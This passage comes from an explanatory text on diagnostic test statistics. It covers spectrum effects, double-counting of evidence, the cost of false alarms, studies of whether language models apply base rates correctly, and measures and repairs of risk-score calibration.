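Suppose the clot tool catches 95% of large clots and 70% of small ones. In the hospital, 80% of clots are large, so the overall sensitivity is 90%. In general practice, people come earlier and only 20% of clots are large, so the sensitivity is 75%. Suppose also that the tool doesn't flag 94% of clot-free patients with no similar condition, but only 74% of those with one, such as a skin infection. If a fifth of the hospital's clot-free patients have a similar condition, the specificity there is 90%. If half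 of the practice's do, it is 84%. The tool's performance on each kind of patient hasn't changed, but at a prevalence of 1% in the practice, its flags are right 4.5% of the time, rather than the 8% that the prior correction alone would have predicted.

Referral can also make a tool less accurate in the hospital than in general practice. If general practitioners refer only patients with swollen legs, nearly everyone at the clinic has a swollen leg, whether or not they have a clot. Swelling then no longer helps identify clots, and a tool that relies on it will raise many more false alarms. An enriched test set can instead make a tool look more accurate than it will be in practice, if the developers filled the set with obvious cases and perfectly healthy volunteers.

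The evaluator can check for spectrum effects by calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for mild and severe cases and for each route of referral. If the hospital's figures differ from the developer's by more than chance would explain, the hospital should use its own figures in Bayes' rule instead of correcting only for prevalence.

Sometimes nobody knows a test's true sensitivity and specificity, because the reference test that supplied the "right" answers is sometimes wrong too. A study can then give only a range for each. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, show that a test known only by such ranges can leave a doctor less certain whichever result comes back. Suppose the sensitivity could be anything from 70% to 95% and the specificity anything from 25% to 60%. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the probability is between 29% and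 50% after a positive result and between 3% and 34% after a negative one. Both ranges include the original 30%, so the doctor can't be sure from either result whether disease is now more or less likely.

They applied this idea to an influential study of chest CT for COVID-19, which had reported a sensitivity of 96.5% measured against a swab test. The data did not rule out that CT was a test of this kind. A sensitivity measured against an imperfect test is therefore less trustworthy than a figure given to one decimal place suggests, though this does not show that the scans were useless.

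### Counting the same evidence twice

People who know about base rates can correct for them twice. Suppose the clinic has corrected its tool, so that the patient with an original output of 60% now gets 11%. Her doctor remembers that the disease is rare here and applies the same correction again, which lowers the odds from 0.122 to 0.010 and the probability to 1%. She may then go home without a test, even though her chance of having the disease is 11%.

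The mistake is harder to spot when the tool accounts for only part of the base rate. If a risk score already uses the patient's age, a doctor who lowers the result because she is only 30 counts her age twice. With a language model, it may be unclear whether the answer already accounts for the setting, since Fukushima and colleagues found that simply describing a case as primary care changed how often the model was right. The tool's documentation should list what goes into the output, and the screen should show which prevalence the tool assumes.

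A doctor can also count a single finding twice by treating the tool as an independent second opinion. Suppose the doctor and the tool each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the prevalence of pneumonia is 5%, and both think an X-ray shows it. If their judgements were independent, meaning that among ill patients, and separately among well ones, a flag from the tool made a flag from the doctor no more likely, the doctor could multiply the odds of pneumonia by 9 twice, and the probability would be 81%. But if both always react to the same shadow on the image, the second opinion adds no information and the probability stays at 32%.

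The truth usually lies between these extremes, and an evaluator can measure it by counting how often the doctor and the tool agree. Suppose that in 10,000 patients, both flag 430 of the 500 ill patients and 600 of the 9,500 well ones. The chance of disease when both flag is 430 ÷ 1,030, or 42%. The doctor's agreement raises the probability by 10 percentage points, whereas independence would imply a rise of 49. The count is valid only if the doctor judges each case before seeing the tool's output.

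Tools that read patient records can also base their scores partly on what doctors already suspect, as the first Epic Sepsis Model appeared to do. When a doctor orders a blood culture because she suspects sepsis, the order itself may raise the score. If the higher score then makes her more confident, she may be treating her own suspicion as new evidence.

### What false alarms cost

A tool with a low predictive value can still be worth using, but someone has to deal with every false alarm. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one ill patient takes about 13 minutes of checking in the specialist clinic, where prevalence is 30%, and nearly four hours in the screening programme, where it is 0.5%. The Epic Sepsis Model had a predictive value of 12% in Michigan, so staff would have checked about seven false alarms for each true one.

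Staff who see mostly false alarms may begin to skip some alarms. If they respond to a random half, a tool with 90% sensitivity finds only 45% of ill patients in practice. Responding to false alarms also takes time from other patients, including ill ones the tool didn't flag. A hospital can reduce the burden by giving flagged patients a cheap second test, provided it doesn't rely on the same finding as the tool. In the screening programme, a second test with 95% sensitivity and specificity would cut the number needing full investigation from 1,040 to about 93, of whom 43 would be ill. It would miss 2 of the 45 ill patients the tool had found.

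The harm to patients depends on how clinicians act on a positive result. In the scaphoid case, Parisien and colleagues calculate that about 28 of 100 such patients would have a positive scan, 24 of them without a fracture. Surgeons who trust the scan would put most of these 24 in a cast or splint unnecessarily. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, 71% of practitioners would have given antibiotics to the man with a positive urine culture, though he had no pain or difficulty urinating and almost certainly no infection that needed treatment.

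In *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, the same prenatal screening test has a positive predictive value of 2% in 20-year-old women and 34% in 42-year-old women, because the chromosomal conditions it screens for become more common with the mother's age. WGBH's *Doctors muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) describes an investigation which found that four major companies selling prenatal screens had overstated their tests' accuracy, and that some women had aborted healthy fetuses after false positives and poor advice from their doctors.

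## Testing whether a language model uses base rates

A doctor who isn't sure what a positive test result means can ask a language model, but the model may neglect the base rate too. If the question gives the prevalence, the model only has to do the arithmetic. If it doesn't, the model has to supply a prevalence from what it learned in training. If the question gives only the patient's location, the model also has to judge how common the disease is there. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so an evaluator has to test each separately.

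### When the question states the prevalence

Language models seem to have the least trouble with the arithmetic. Wang and Redelmeier found no marked bias in GPT-4, released in March 2023, in only one case, which concerned a positive result on a screening test for a virus. The responses corrected for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other. But a response can correct for false positives and still give the wrong probability.

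Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, asked GPT-4 to estimate probabilities for five cases from the survey by Morgan and colleagues. They ran each case 100 times on 21 October 2023 and compared the answers with those of the survey's 553 practitioners. Four of the cases describe a patient without giving a prevalence. The fifth is a word problem that supplies the figures needed to calculate the chance of disease after a positive result, which is 2%. GPT-4's median answer to this problem was 2%, with an average error of 0.04 percentage points, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%, with an average error of 74 points.

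This result may overstate how well GPT-4 uses base rates. The well-known 1978 question also has the answer 2%, and papers have repeated it for decades, so the model may have learned the answer from them. An evaluator can guard against this by changing the numbers in the question.

### When the model has to supply the prevalence

The other four cases are the survey cases from the previous section. The table gives GPT-4's median estimates, followed in brackets by the range the research evidence supports.

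| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 72% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 25% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 1–2% (0.2–0.3%) | 8% (3–9%) | 0.2% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 3% (1–4%) | 69% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–3%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 26% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

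(For breast cancer before the test, Rodman and colleagues print a median of 1% but put the middle half of the answers at exactly 2%, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.)

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners before the test and after a negative result in all four cases. Part of this advantage arises because the model's hundred runs varied less than the answers of the 553 practitioners, some of whom gave very high figures. In the urinary case, the model's median estimate before the test was 26%, further from the truth than the practitioners' 20%, but its average error was 26 points and theirs was 32. Average error is useful for choosing between the model and a randomly picked practitioner, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has the right base rate.

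After a positive result, GPT-4 was more accurate than the practitioners for breast cancer, about as inaccurate for pneumonia and heart disease, and worse for urinary infection. The heart disease case is the most revealing because GPT-4 produced a good base rate and then failed to use it. Its estimate before the exercise test was 3%, which was within the range of the evidence. The test has a likelihood ratio between 2 and 2.7, so a positive result should have raised the estimate to between 6% and 8%. GPT-4 raised it to 69%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 72, more than three times the 21 that the practitioners had in effect applied.

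The negative result gave 5%, which is also higher than 3%. The probability of disease before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a positive and a negative result, so if a positive result raises it, a negative one must lower it. If both results raise the estimated risk, the estimate before the test should have been higher. These figures are medians over 100 runs, so some single runs may have been more consistent. The check is easy and needs no medical evidence.

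In the mammogram case, two errors nearly cancelled. GPT-4's estimate before the test was several times too high, and it then gave the test too little weight, with a likelihood ratio somewhere between 4 and 9 when the evidence implies at least 10. Its final estimate of 8% was inside the correct range, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the model reasoned well.

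The error in the urinary case began with the question, which described the man's problem as a urinary infection. Rodman and colleagues point out that some practitioners recognised that he probably had harmless bacteria, while GPT-4 seems to have assumed he had an infection.

### Real patient records

These cases are short and simple. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Doctors had established that 43% of them had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing observations into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) and Llama3-70B-chat (2024).

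The researchers asked the model to state a probability as a percentage. They also asked it a yes-or-no question and calculated the probability it gave to each answer as its next word. The average AUROC was 0.51 for the stated percentages and 0.50 for the next-word probabilities, about the same as guessing. A conventional model trained on the same data did better on all three conditions, so the records contained useful information.

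That comparison is slightly unfair, because the conventional model had learned how common each condition was among this hospital's patients, and the language models weren't given that information. But not having the local prevalence can't explain an AUROC at chance level, so the language models also failed to interpret the findings.

The next-word probability was always between 32% and 34%, whatever the patient's condition. On average, it was about 10 percentage points too low for sepsis, 17 too high for the abnormal rhythm and 22 too high for heart failure. This mostly explains why calibration was worse for the rarer conditions, since a model that gives everyone a risk of one in three overestimates most when few people are ill. The probability of the word "yes" reflects what the model has learned about text, so there is no reason to expect it to match the share of patients who have a disease.

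The stated percentages were often worse. For heart failure, Llama 3's average gap between stated risk and observed frequency was 77 points, so it must have given most patients a very high risk, though only 11% had the condition. Adding the patient's sex to the text cut the gap to 1 point, and adding race or ethnicity instead also nearly eliminated it. None of these facts could change a patient's true risk by nearly that much, so good calibration with one version of a prompt is weak evidence of good calibration with another.

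### Prevalence in different groups of patients

A model can also be wrong about who gets a disease. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients with each of 18 diseases and compared them with US figures. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black people and in women. GPT-4 made 966 of the 1,000 patients Black and 835 female. It also exaggerated how much more common rheumatoid arthritis is in women, who made up 97% of the patients whose sex it gave. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally, most of its patients were men.

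Such exaggeration would distort diagnosis. Suppose a group makes up 15% of a population and 40% of the patients with some disease. Its members are then about 4 times as likely as other people to have it. If a model exaggerated the group's share of patients to 97%, that would imply its members were about 180 times as likely to have the disease. The model would then diagnose it far too often inside the group and miss cases outside.

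A model asked for an example patient may write the most typical one, though, as a teacher might, and doing so every time doesn't prove that it would misjudge a real patient. Zack and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases in which the list of likely diagnoses should not depend on race or sex. Changing only those details significantly altered where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven cases. For a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, it correctly put glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men. For the others, it put gonorrhoea of the throat first.

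Newer models that reason before answering still show the stereotypes. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both released in January 2025. Across the 18 diseases, the median excess of Black patients was 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 in the published GPT-4 results. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning correctly described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group but never included a figure for how much more.

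### When only the setting changes

Fukushima and colleagues tested whether a model adjusts to the setting. They ran 322 quiz cases published in the journal *Radiology* between 1998 and 2023 through Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024), with three different introductions. The model had to list three possible diagnoses, and an answer counted as right if the correct one was among them.

The model was right in 64.9% of cases with no context, 70.2% when the introduction described them as quiz cases, and 59.9% when it described the patient as having come to a primary care clinic. In one case, the patient had a rare bacterial infection of the pelvis linked to a contraceptive coil. The model listed the infection when the introduction mentioned the quiz, but otherwise listed more common diseases.

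These results show that the model responds to information about prevalence, but not that it responds correctly. Suppose a scan fits a rare disease 50 times better than it fits a common one. If the two are equally frequent in the quiz, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the rare disease. If the common disease is 1,000 times as frequent in general practice, the odds there are 20 to 1 against the rare one. The best answer depends on the setting, so the lower score may mean that the model adjusted sensibly to a false statement about where the patient was. But it would have switched to the common disease whether it adjusted the odds by a factor of 60, 1,000 or a million. Because the model gave no probabilities, counting its right answers can't show which adjustment it made.

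The introductions also changed more than the setting. The one about the quiz stated that rare diseases were more likely, so the model didn't have to work this out. The one about primary care also told the model to act as an experienced primary care physician, and that instruction by itself might have affected its answers. If we count only the first diagnosis on the list, the gain from mentioning the quiz (57.8% to 60.2%) was small enough to be due to chance, though the loss from mentioning primary care was still significant.

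Zack and colleagues found a clearer case of a wrong adjustment. When they told GPT-4 that the request came from a medical educator in Canada, it invented more White patients for most diseases than when they named the United States, although Canada's population is more racially diverse.

### Whether a model's answers fit together

A model may state a 30% risk of disease but make decisions that don't fit that risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, examined whether a model's stated probabilities and its decisions could come from one rational decision-maker. They tested GPT-5 (August 2025) with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout (April 2025). No study described here covers a model released in 2026.

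The models worked on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. In one conversation, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, they gave it the same findings and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

Their main test compares the model's decisions for patients to whom it gave the same probability of a condition, say 30%. If it diagnosed the condition more often in those who turned out to have it, its decisions must have used information that the 30% left out. A rational decision-maker that had honestly reported its probability wouldn't show this pattern, however it weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict version of this test.

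Many of the failures were mild. Knowing whether the patient was really ill improved predictions of the model's decision by 0% to 23%. For GPT-5, the improvement was 0.2% to 12% with high reasoning and 3% to 16% with minimal reasoning. A higher stated probability also nearly always made a model more likely to choose "yes" over "no". Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities can be a useful guide to a model's behaviour if someone checks them for the particular model and task.

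Another of their tests bears directly on base rates. The probability for a whole group must equal the average of its subgroups' probabilities, weighted by subgroup size. Suppose a model gives a feverish child a 10% chance of serious infection, but gives 20% if the child is drowsy and 12% if not. These estimates break the rule, because a weighted average of 20% and 12% can't be below 12%. GPT-4's estimates for the exercise test broke it too. The language models were typically much less consistent in this way than a simple statistical model, and those that had done well on decisions were not reliably more consistent.

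A model could pass all of these tests and still give wrong probabilities. For example, its probabilities could be perfectly coherent even if it overestimated the prevalence of every disease tenfold.

### A protocol with varying prevalence

The most direct test keeps the patient's findings fixed, changes the stated prevalence, and compares the model's answers with those given by Bayes' rule. For example, the case might include a positive blood test with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 93%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. These figures are unusual so that the model is unlikely to have seen the problem before. The table shows the correct answers and those of two invented models.

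| Stated prevalence | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Likelihood ratio B in effect applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 84% | 30% | 85 |
| 2% | 20% | 84% | 40% | 33 |
| 10% | 57% | 84% | 60% | 14 |
| 30% | 84% | 84% | 75% | 7 |
| 60% | 95% | 84% | 85% | 4 |

Model A gives the sensitivity as its answer at every prevalence. At a prevalence of 30% this happens to be correct, so a test that used only that value would miss the error. Model B's answer rises with the prevalence, so it would pass a test that checked only the direction of change. But the likelihood ratio implied by the answers should be 12 in every row, and Model B's falls from 85 to 4.

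A single number can summarise how much of the prevalence a model uses:

share used = (ln odds of last answer − ln odds of first answer) ÷ (ln odds of last prevalence − ln odds of first prevalence)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The correct answers give 1 and model A gives 0. Model B gives (1.73 + 0.85) ÷ (0.41 + 5.29), or 0.45, so it moves a little under half as far as it should. A result above 1 would mean the model overreacts. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on a series of coin flips. Their estimates usually moved the right way, but small models tended to underreact, staying too close to the middle, and larger ones often overreacted, going too far towards 0 or 1.

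The wording has to make clear that the stated figure is a prevalence and not someone's estimate for this patient. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports a related experiment with intensive care records. Zeng and Zhang held each patient's data fixed and gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, an earlier risk estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The model's own estimate was on average 26 percentage points higher when the earlier estimate was 90% than when it was 10%. In about 30% of cases, the model's estimate fell at least once when the earlier estimate was raised. Those falls are hard to defend, but nobody can say whether 26 points was too much or too little, because an earlier estimate for the same patient may already include some of the same findings.

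The evaluator should ask each question in a fresh conversation. When Zeng and Zhang gave the model its previous estimate, its next one was further from the outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%. The evaluator should also ask each question many times, as Rodman and colleagues did, and report the spread as well as the median. A control version of the question, with an added sentence that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, shows how much the answer changes when it shouldn't.

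The next step is to remove the stated prevalence and name only the setting, such as a general practice, an emergency department or a specialist clinic. Everything else, including the role the model is asked to play, should stay the same. Dividing the odds of the model's answer by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of the prevalence implied by that answer. Suppose the question describes the alarm from Anna's practice, which has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the model answers 50%. The odds of that answer are 1, and dividing by 9 gives odds of 1/9, or a prevalence of 10%. That was the hospital's figure, but the practice's is 1%. The evaluator needs the real local prevalence for each setting to judge the answers. If the answers imply the same prevalence in every setting, the model hasn't adjusted for the setting.

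Asking for each part of the calculation separately also helps. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which uses a non-medical puzzle, has separate prompts for the probability before the evidence, the probability after it, and how common the evidence is in each group. If a model gives a good estimate of the prevalence when asked but its final answer implies a different one, as in GPT-4's heart case, the fault is in how it combines the figures.

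The last check is whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive diagnoses add up to more than 100%. The evaluator asks, in separate conversations, for the probability that each of several diseases is the main cause of a patient's chest pain. If the answers are 45% for a heart attack, 40% for a blood clot in the lung and 35% for pneumonia, they add up to 120%, so at least one must be too high. The phrase "main cause" matters because a patient can have pneumonia and a clot at once. The puzzle study required the model's probabilities for its two options to add up to 100%, which suits that study's purpose but would hide this error. A total below 100% is acceptable because the pain may have another cause, but it doesn't show that any of the figures is right.

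If a model uses prevalences well when given them but estimates them poorly itself, the hospital can put its own figures into the prompt. General advice to consider prevalence doesn't replace those figures. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease was in different groups, the patients it invented barely changed. If the model gets the arithmetic wrong even with the right prevalence, a few lines of ordinary software can apply Bayes' rule instead.

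## Measuring whether a risk score's probabilities are right

A hospital can adjust a tool's probabilities to its own prevalence only if they were accurate to begin with. An evaluator checks this by comparing the predicted risks with how many patients turned out to be ill. No single measure is enough, so it makes sense to start with the crudest, which needs the fewest patients, and finish with one that weights errors by their effect on treatment.

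Suppose a tool estimates the risk of a disease in 1,000 patients. To keep the arithmetic short, it gives only three different answers.

| Stated risk | Patients | Expected ill | Actually ill | Share ill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 18 | 3% (2–5%) |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 54 | 18% (14–23%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50% (40–60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 122 | 12.2% |

The tool ranks these patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but it overstated the risk in every group.

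### Expected and observed cases

The sum of the stated probabilities is the number of cases the tool expected, here 200. The first measure compares it with the number observed:

O:E ratio = observed cases ÷ sum of the stated probabilities = 122 ÷ 200 = 0.61

The tool overestimates risk on average if the ratio is below 1 and underestimates it if the ratio is above 1. The 95% interval here is about 0.51 to 0.71, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overestimate. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, underestimated risk when Van Calster and colleagues applied it to 894 women in their 2024 overview. Its ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

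The ratio misses errors that cancel out. Suppose another tool gives 500 patients a risk of 22%, and 27% of them are ill, and gives 500 others a risk of 38%, and 33% of them are ill. The expected and observed totals are both 300, so the ratio is 1, although the risks are too low for the first group and too high for the second. A good ratio in the developer's own data means little, because fitting a model normally makes the expected number of cases match the observed number in that data.

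### The intercept and the slope

The next two measures use log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale a risk of 50% is 0, lower risks are negative and higher risks are positive. The calibration intercept is the constant an evaluator has to add to every patient's log odds to make the expected number of cases match the observed one:

ln(odds of disease) = intercept + ln(odds the tool states)

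For the tool in the table, the intercept is −0.86 (95% interval −1.09 to −0.63). Adding −0.86 to the log odds multiplies the odds by 0.42. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. Like the O:E ratio, the intercept describes only the average.

The calibration slope measures whether the stated risks are too spread out. It comes from a second model, which lets the software stretch or shrink the log odds as well as shift them:

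ln(odds of disease) = constant + slope × ln(odds the tool states)

The target slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the risks are too extreme (too close to 0% or 100%), which is the usual sign of overfitting. A slope above 1 means that the risks are too close to the average. The tool in the table has a slope of 0.79 (0.66 to 0.93). The tool whose errors cancelled has a slope of 0.37, which shows a problem that was not visible in its O:E ratio.

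The slope doesn't measure calibration by itself, despite its name. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers explicitly interpreted it as if it did. If a tool doubled every patient's true odds, its slope would be exactly 1, but all its probabilities would be wrong. Even an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 together don't guarantee accurate risks, as Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019, because both come from fitting a straight line to a relationship that may be curved.

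The direction of these numbers is easy to confuse. A supplementary table in the 2024 overview reverses the meaning of the slope, describing predictions with a slope above 1 as too extreme, though the main text is correct.

### The calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who were ill on the vertical axis. Accurate risks lie on the diagonal. The three groups in the table would appear at 3%, 18% and 50%, all below the diagonal.

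Most tools give hundreds of different risks, so the evaluator has to combine patients. One way is to sort them by stated risk into ten groups of equal size and plot one point for each group. Another is to draw a smooth curve with a method such as loess, which estimates the share ill at each stated risk from the patients with similar stated risks and gives the closest ones the most weight. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the curve because one group can contain patients with very different risks and the plot changes with the grouping. The curve needs a band showing its 95% interval. A histogram of the stated risks beneath it also helps, because the top end of a curve often depends on a few patients.

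The calibration plot is the most informative of these measures. It can show that a tool overestimates risk in one range and underestimates it in another. But a subgroup can be badly calibrated without the plot showing it. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, and 200 of them are ill. The plot would show a single point exactly on the diagonal. But if 50 of the ill patients are among the 500 younger patients and 150 are among the 500 older ones, the true risks are 10% and 30%, so the tool overestimates risk for the younger group and underestimates it for the older one. Evaluators can check for this by drawing separate plots for subgroups chosen in advance, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after the menopause.

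Some papers report a significance test instead, usually the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. A large P value (no significant miscalibration) may mean only that the study was small, and in a very large study a trivial error can be statistically significant. The P value also doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test in both of their papers.

### Expected calibration error

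Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. The evaluator sorts patients into groups, or bins, by stated risk and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over the bins of (share of patients in the bin × |average stated risk − share ill|)

For the table, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.078, so the stated risks were wrong by 7.8 percentage points on average. The vertical bars remove the sign of each gap, so a tool that understates risk could have the same ECE.

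The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For the tool that gave risks of 22% and 38%, ten bins of equal width separate the two groups and the ECE is 0.05. Five bins put both groups between 20% and 40%, the errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. A supplier could try several binnings and publish the one with the lowest ECE, so the evaluator should fix the bins beforehand. The integrated calibration index avoids bins by averaging the distance between each patient's stated risk and the smooth curve, but it depends on how much the curve is smoothed.

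Chance raises the ECE because random gaps in either direction add to it. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each to test a model whose probabilities were exactly right, and its ECE averaged 0.033. An ECE of 0.03 from a local test of that size may therefore be due entirely to chance.

Papers on image-reading tools often use the same name for a different quantity, which compares the tool's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. The two measures can give opposite results. A 5% risk from the tool in the table counts as 95% confidence that the patient is well. On this measure, the tool's average confidence is 86% and its answers are right 87.8% of the time, so it appears slightly underconfident, even though it predicted 64% more cases than there were.

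The ECE can also expose a mistake elsewhere in a paper. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a calibration intercept of −1.83 and an ECE of 0.341, and concludes that its model underestimated risk. By the usual convention, a negative intercept means that the model overestimated risk, and the ECE confirms that it did. The ECE is the average gap between stated and observed risk, so it can't be larger than the average stated risk plus the observed rate of 14.7%. If the model had underestimated risk, its average stated risk would have been below 14.7% and its ECE below 0.294, but the reported ECE is 0.341.

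### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for well:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. An ill patient with a stated risk of 80% adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and a well patient with the same stated risk adds 0.64. The average for the tool in the table is 0.100.

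Suppose someone tells all 1,000 patients that their risk is 12.2%. The O:E ratio is 1 and the ECE is 0, both better than the tool's, even though this prediction doesn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The Brier score depends on separation as well as calibration, so it correctly ranks the tool (0.100) ahead of the constant prediction (0.107).

The difference is small because the tool's miscalibration cancels most of the benefit of its good ranking. If it had given its three groups their correct risks (3%, 18% and 50%), it would have scored 0.087. A reader couldn't have learned this from the score alone, since a poor score can come from bad ranking, bad calibration or both.

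Scores from hospitals with different prevalences aren't comparable either. A constant prediction equal to the prevalence scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill, 0.09 when 10% are and 0.01 when 1% are, so a score of 0.05 would be excellent at 50% prevalence and terrible at 1%. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this by dividing the tool's score by the constant prediction's and subtracting the result from 1. A scaled score of 0 means the tool is no better than the constant prediction, and 1 is perfect. The tool in the table gets 0.06, and ADNEX got 0.47.

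### How many patients it takes

Measuring calibration usually takes more patients than measuring ranking. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show why with a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate. They assumed that the model's probabilities were exactly right and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated in each. Studies this small could make even a correct model look miscalibrated. At stated risks below 5%, the calibration curves' estimates of the share who deteriorated ranged from 0% to about 30%. At a stated risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.

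A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. For the COVID-19 model, the curves would still have varied by 20 to 25 percentage points with the smaller sample and 15 to 20 with the larger. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the number for each tool from the expected prevalence, the AUROC, the spread of the stated risks and the precision the evaluator wants. For the COVID-19 model, a confidence interval 0.3 wide around the calibration slope required 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate, while an interval 0.1 wide around the AUROC required only 347. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 would have taken 2,137 patients and made the curve only slightly more precise. The pmvalsampsize package for Stata and R does the calculation.

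The width of the slope's interval depends on both the number of cases and the spread of the stated risks. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated a model for blood clots in the leg, and the interval averaged 0.46 wide with about 100 cases and 0.33 with about 200. In the invented example, it is only 0.27 wide with 122 cases because the stated risks are so far apart. If a tool's patients all have similar risks, it takes more patients to measure the slope equally precisely.

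With very few cases, the slope is too uncertain to be much use. The gestational diabetes study had 23 cases among 160 women, and its slope of 0.56 had an interval from 0.11 to 1.09, so the model could have been severely overfitted or not overfitted at all. At Anna's practice, where 1% of patients have a clot, it would take 10,000 patients to get even 100 cases. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to leave out the curve in a small dataset and report only the intercept and slope. A single practice may have only enough data for an O:E ratio.

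A hospital that already has a dataset can run the calculation in reverse to see how precise its results will be before doing the analysis. *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* used the same package to check whether its existing samples were large enough. The target has to be higher if some records will be incomplete. For example, if 5% are unusable, a study that needs 949 complete records has to collect 999.

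### Why neural networks tend to overstate confidence

Neural networks, the models behind most image readers, have a reputation for overconfidence that comes largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

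Guo and colleagues explain miscalibration by how networks learn. For each training case, the network incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right label. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new cases, but with more confidence. In one training run, the network's probabilities for new images got worse, as measured by the penalty, while its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues also linked miscalibration to wider networks and to weaker use of weight decay, a technique that limits overfitting, but they did not claim to have proved the causes.

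Later work found that more accurate networks are not necessarily more overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families. Several of the newest and most accurate designs, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on distorted or otherwise shifted ones, though shifts generally harmed both accuracy and calibration. Using up to 300 times as many training images had no consistent effect on calibration, so Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters more.

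Both studies used everyday images, and training on a few thousand scans may bring the overfitting back. An evaluator can't infer a medical tool's calibration from the type of network it uses.

### Repairing the probabilities

A hospital can often repair a tool's probabilities without changing the model by passing each output through a formula. The table shows the results of four repairs to the example tool, which should have given risks of 3%, 18% and 50%.

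| Repair | Risks after repair | ECE after repair | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, 30%, 80% | 0.078 | Nothing |
| Shift the intercept | 2.2%, 15.4%, 62.9% | 0.026 | One number |
| Refit the intercept and slope | 3.5%, 16.0%, 52.8% | 0.012 | Two numbers |
| Temperature scaling | 4.0%, 28.6%, 81.8% | 0.069 | One number |
| Isotonic regression | 3%, 18%, 50% | 0 | One risk for each step |

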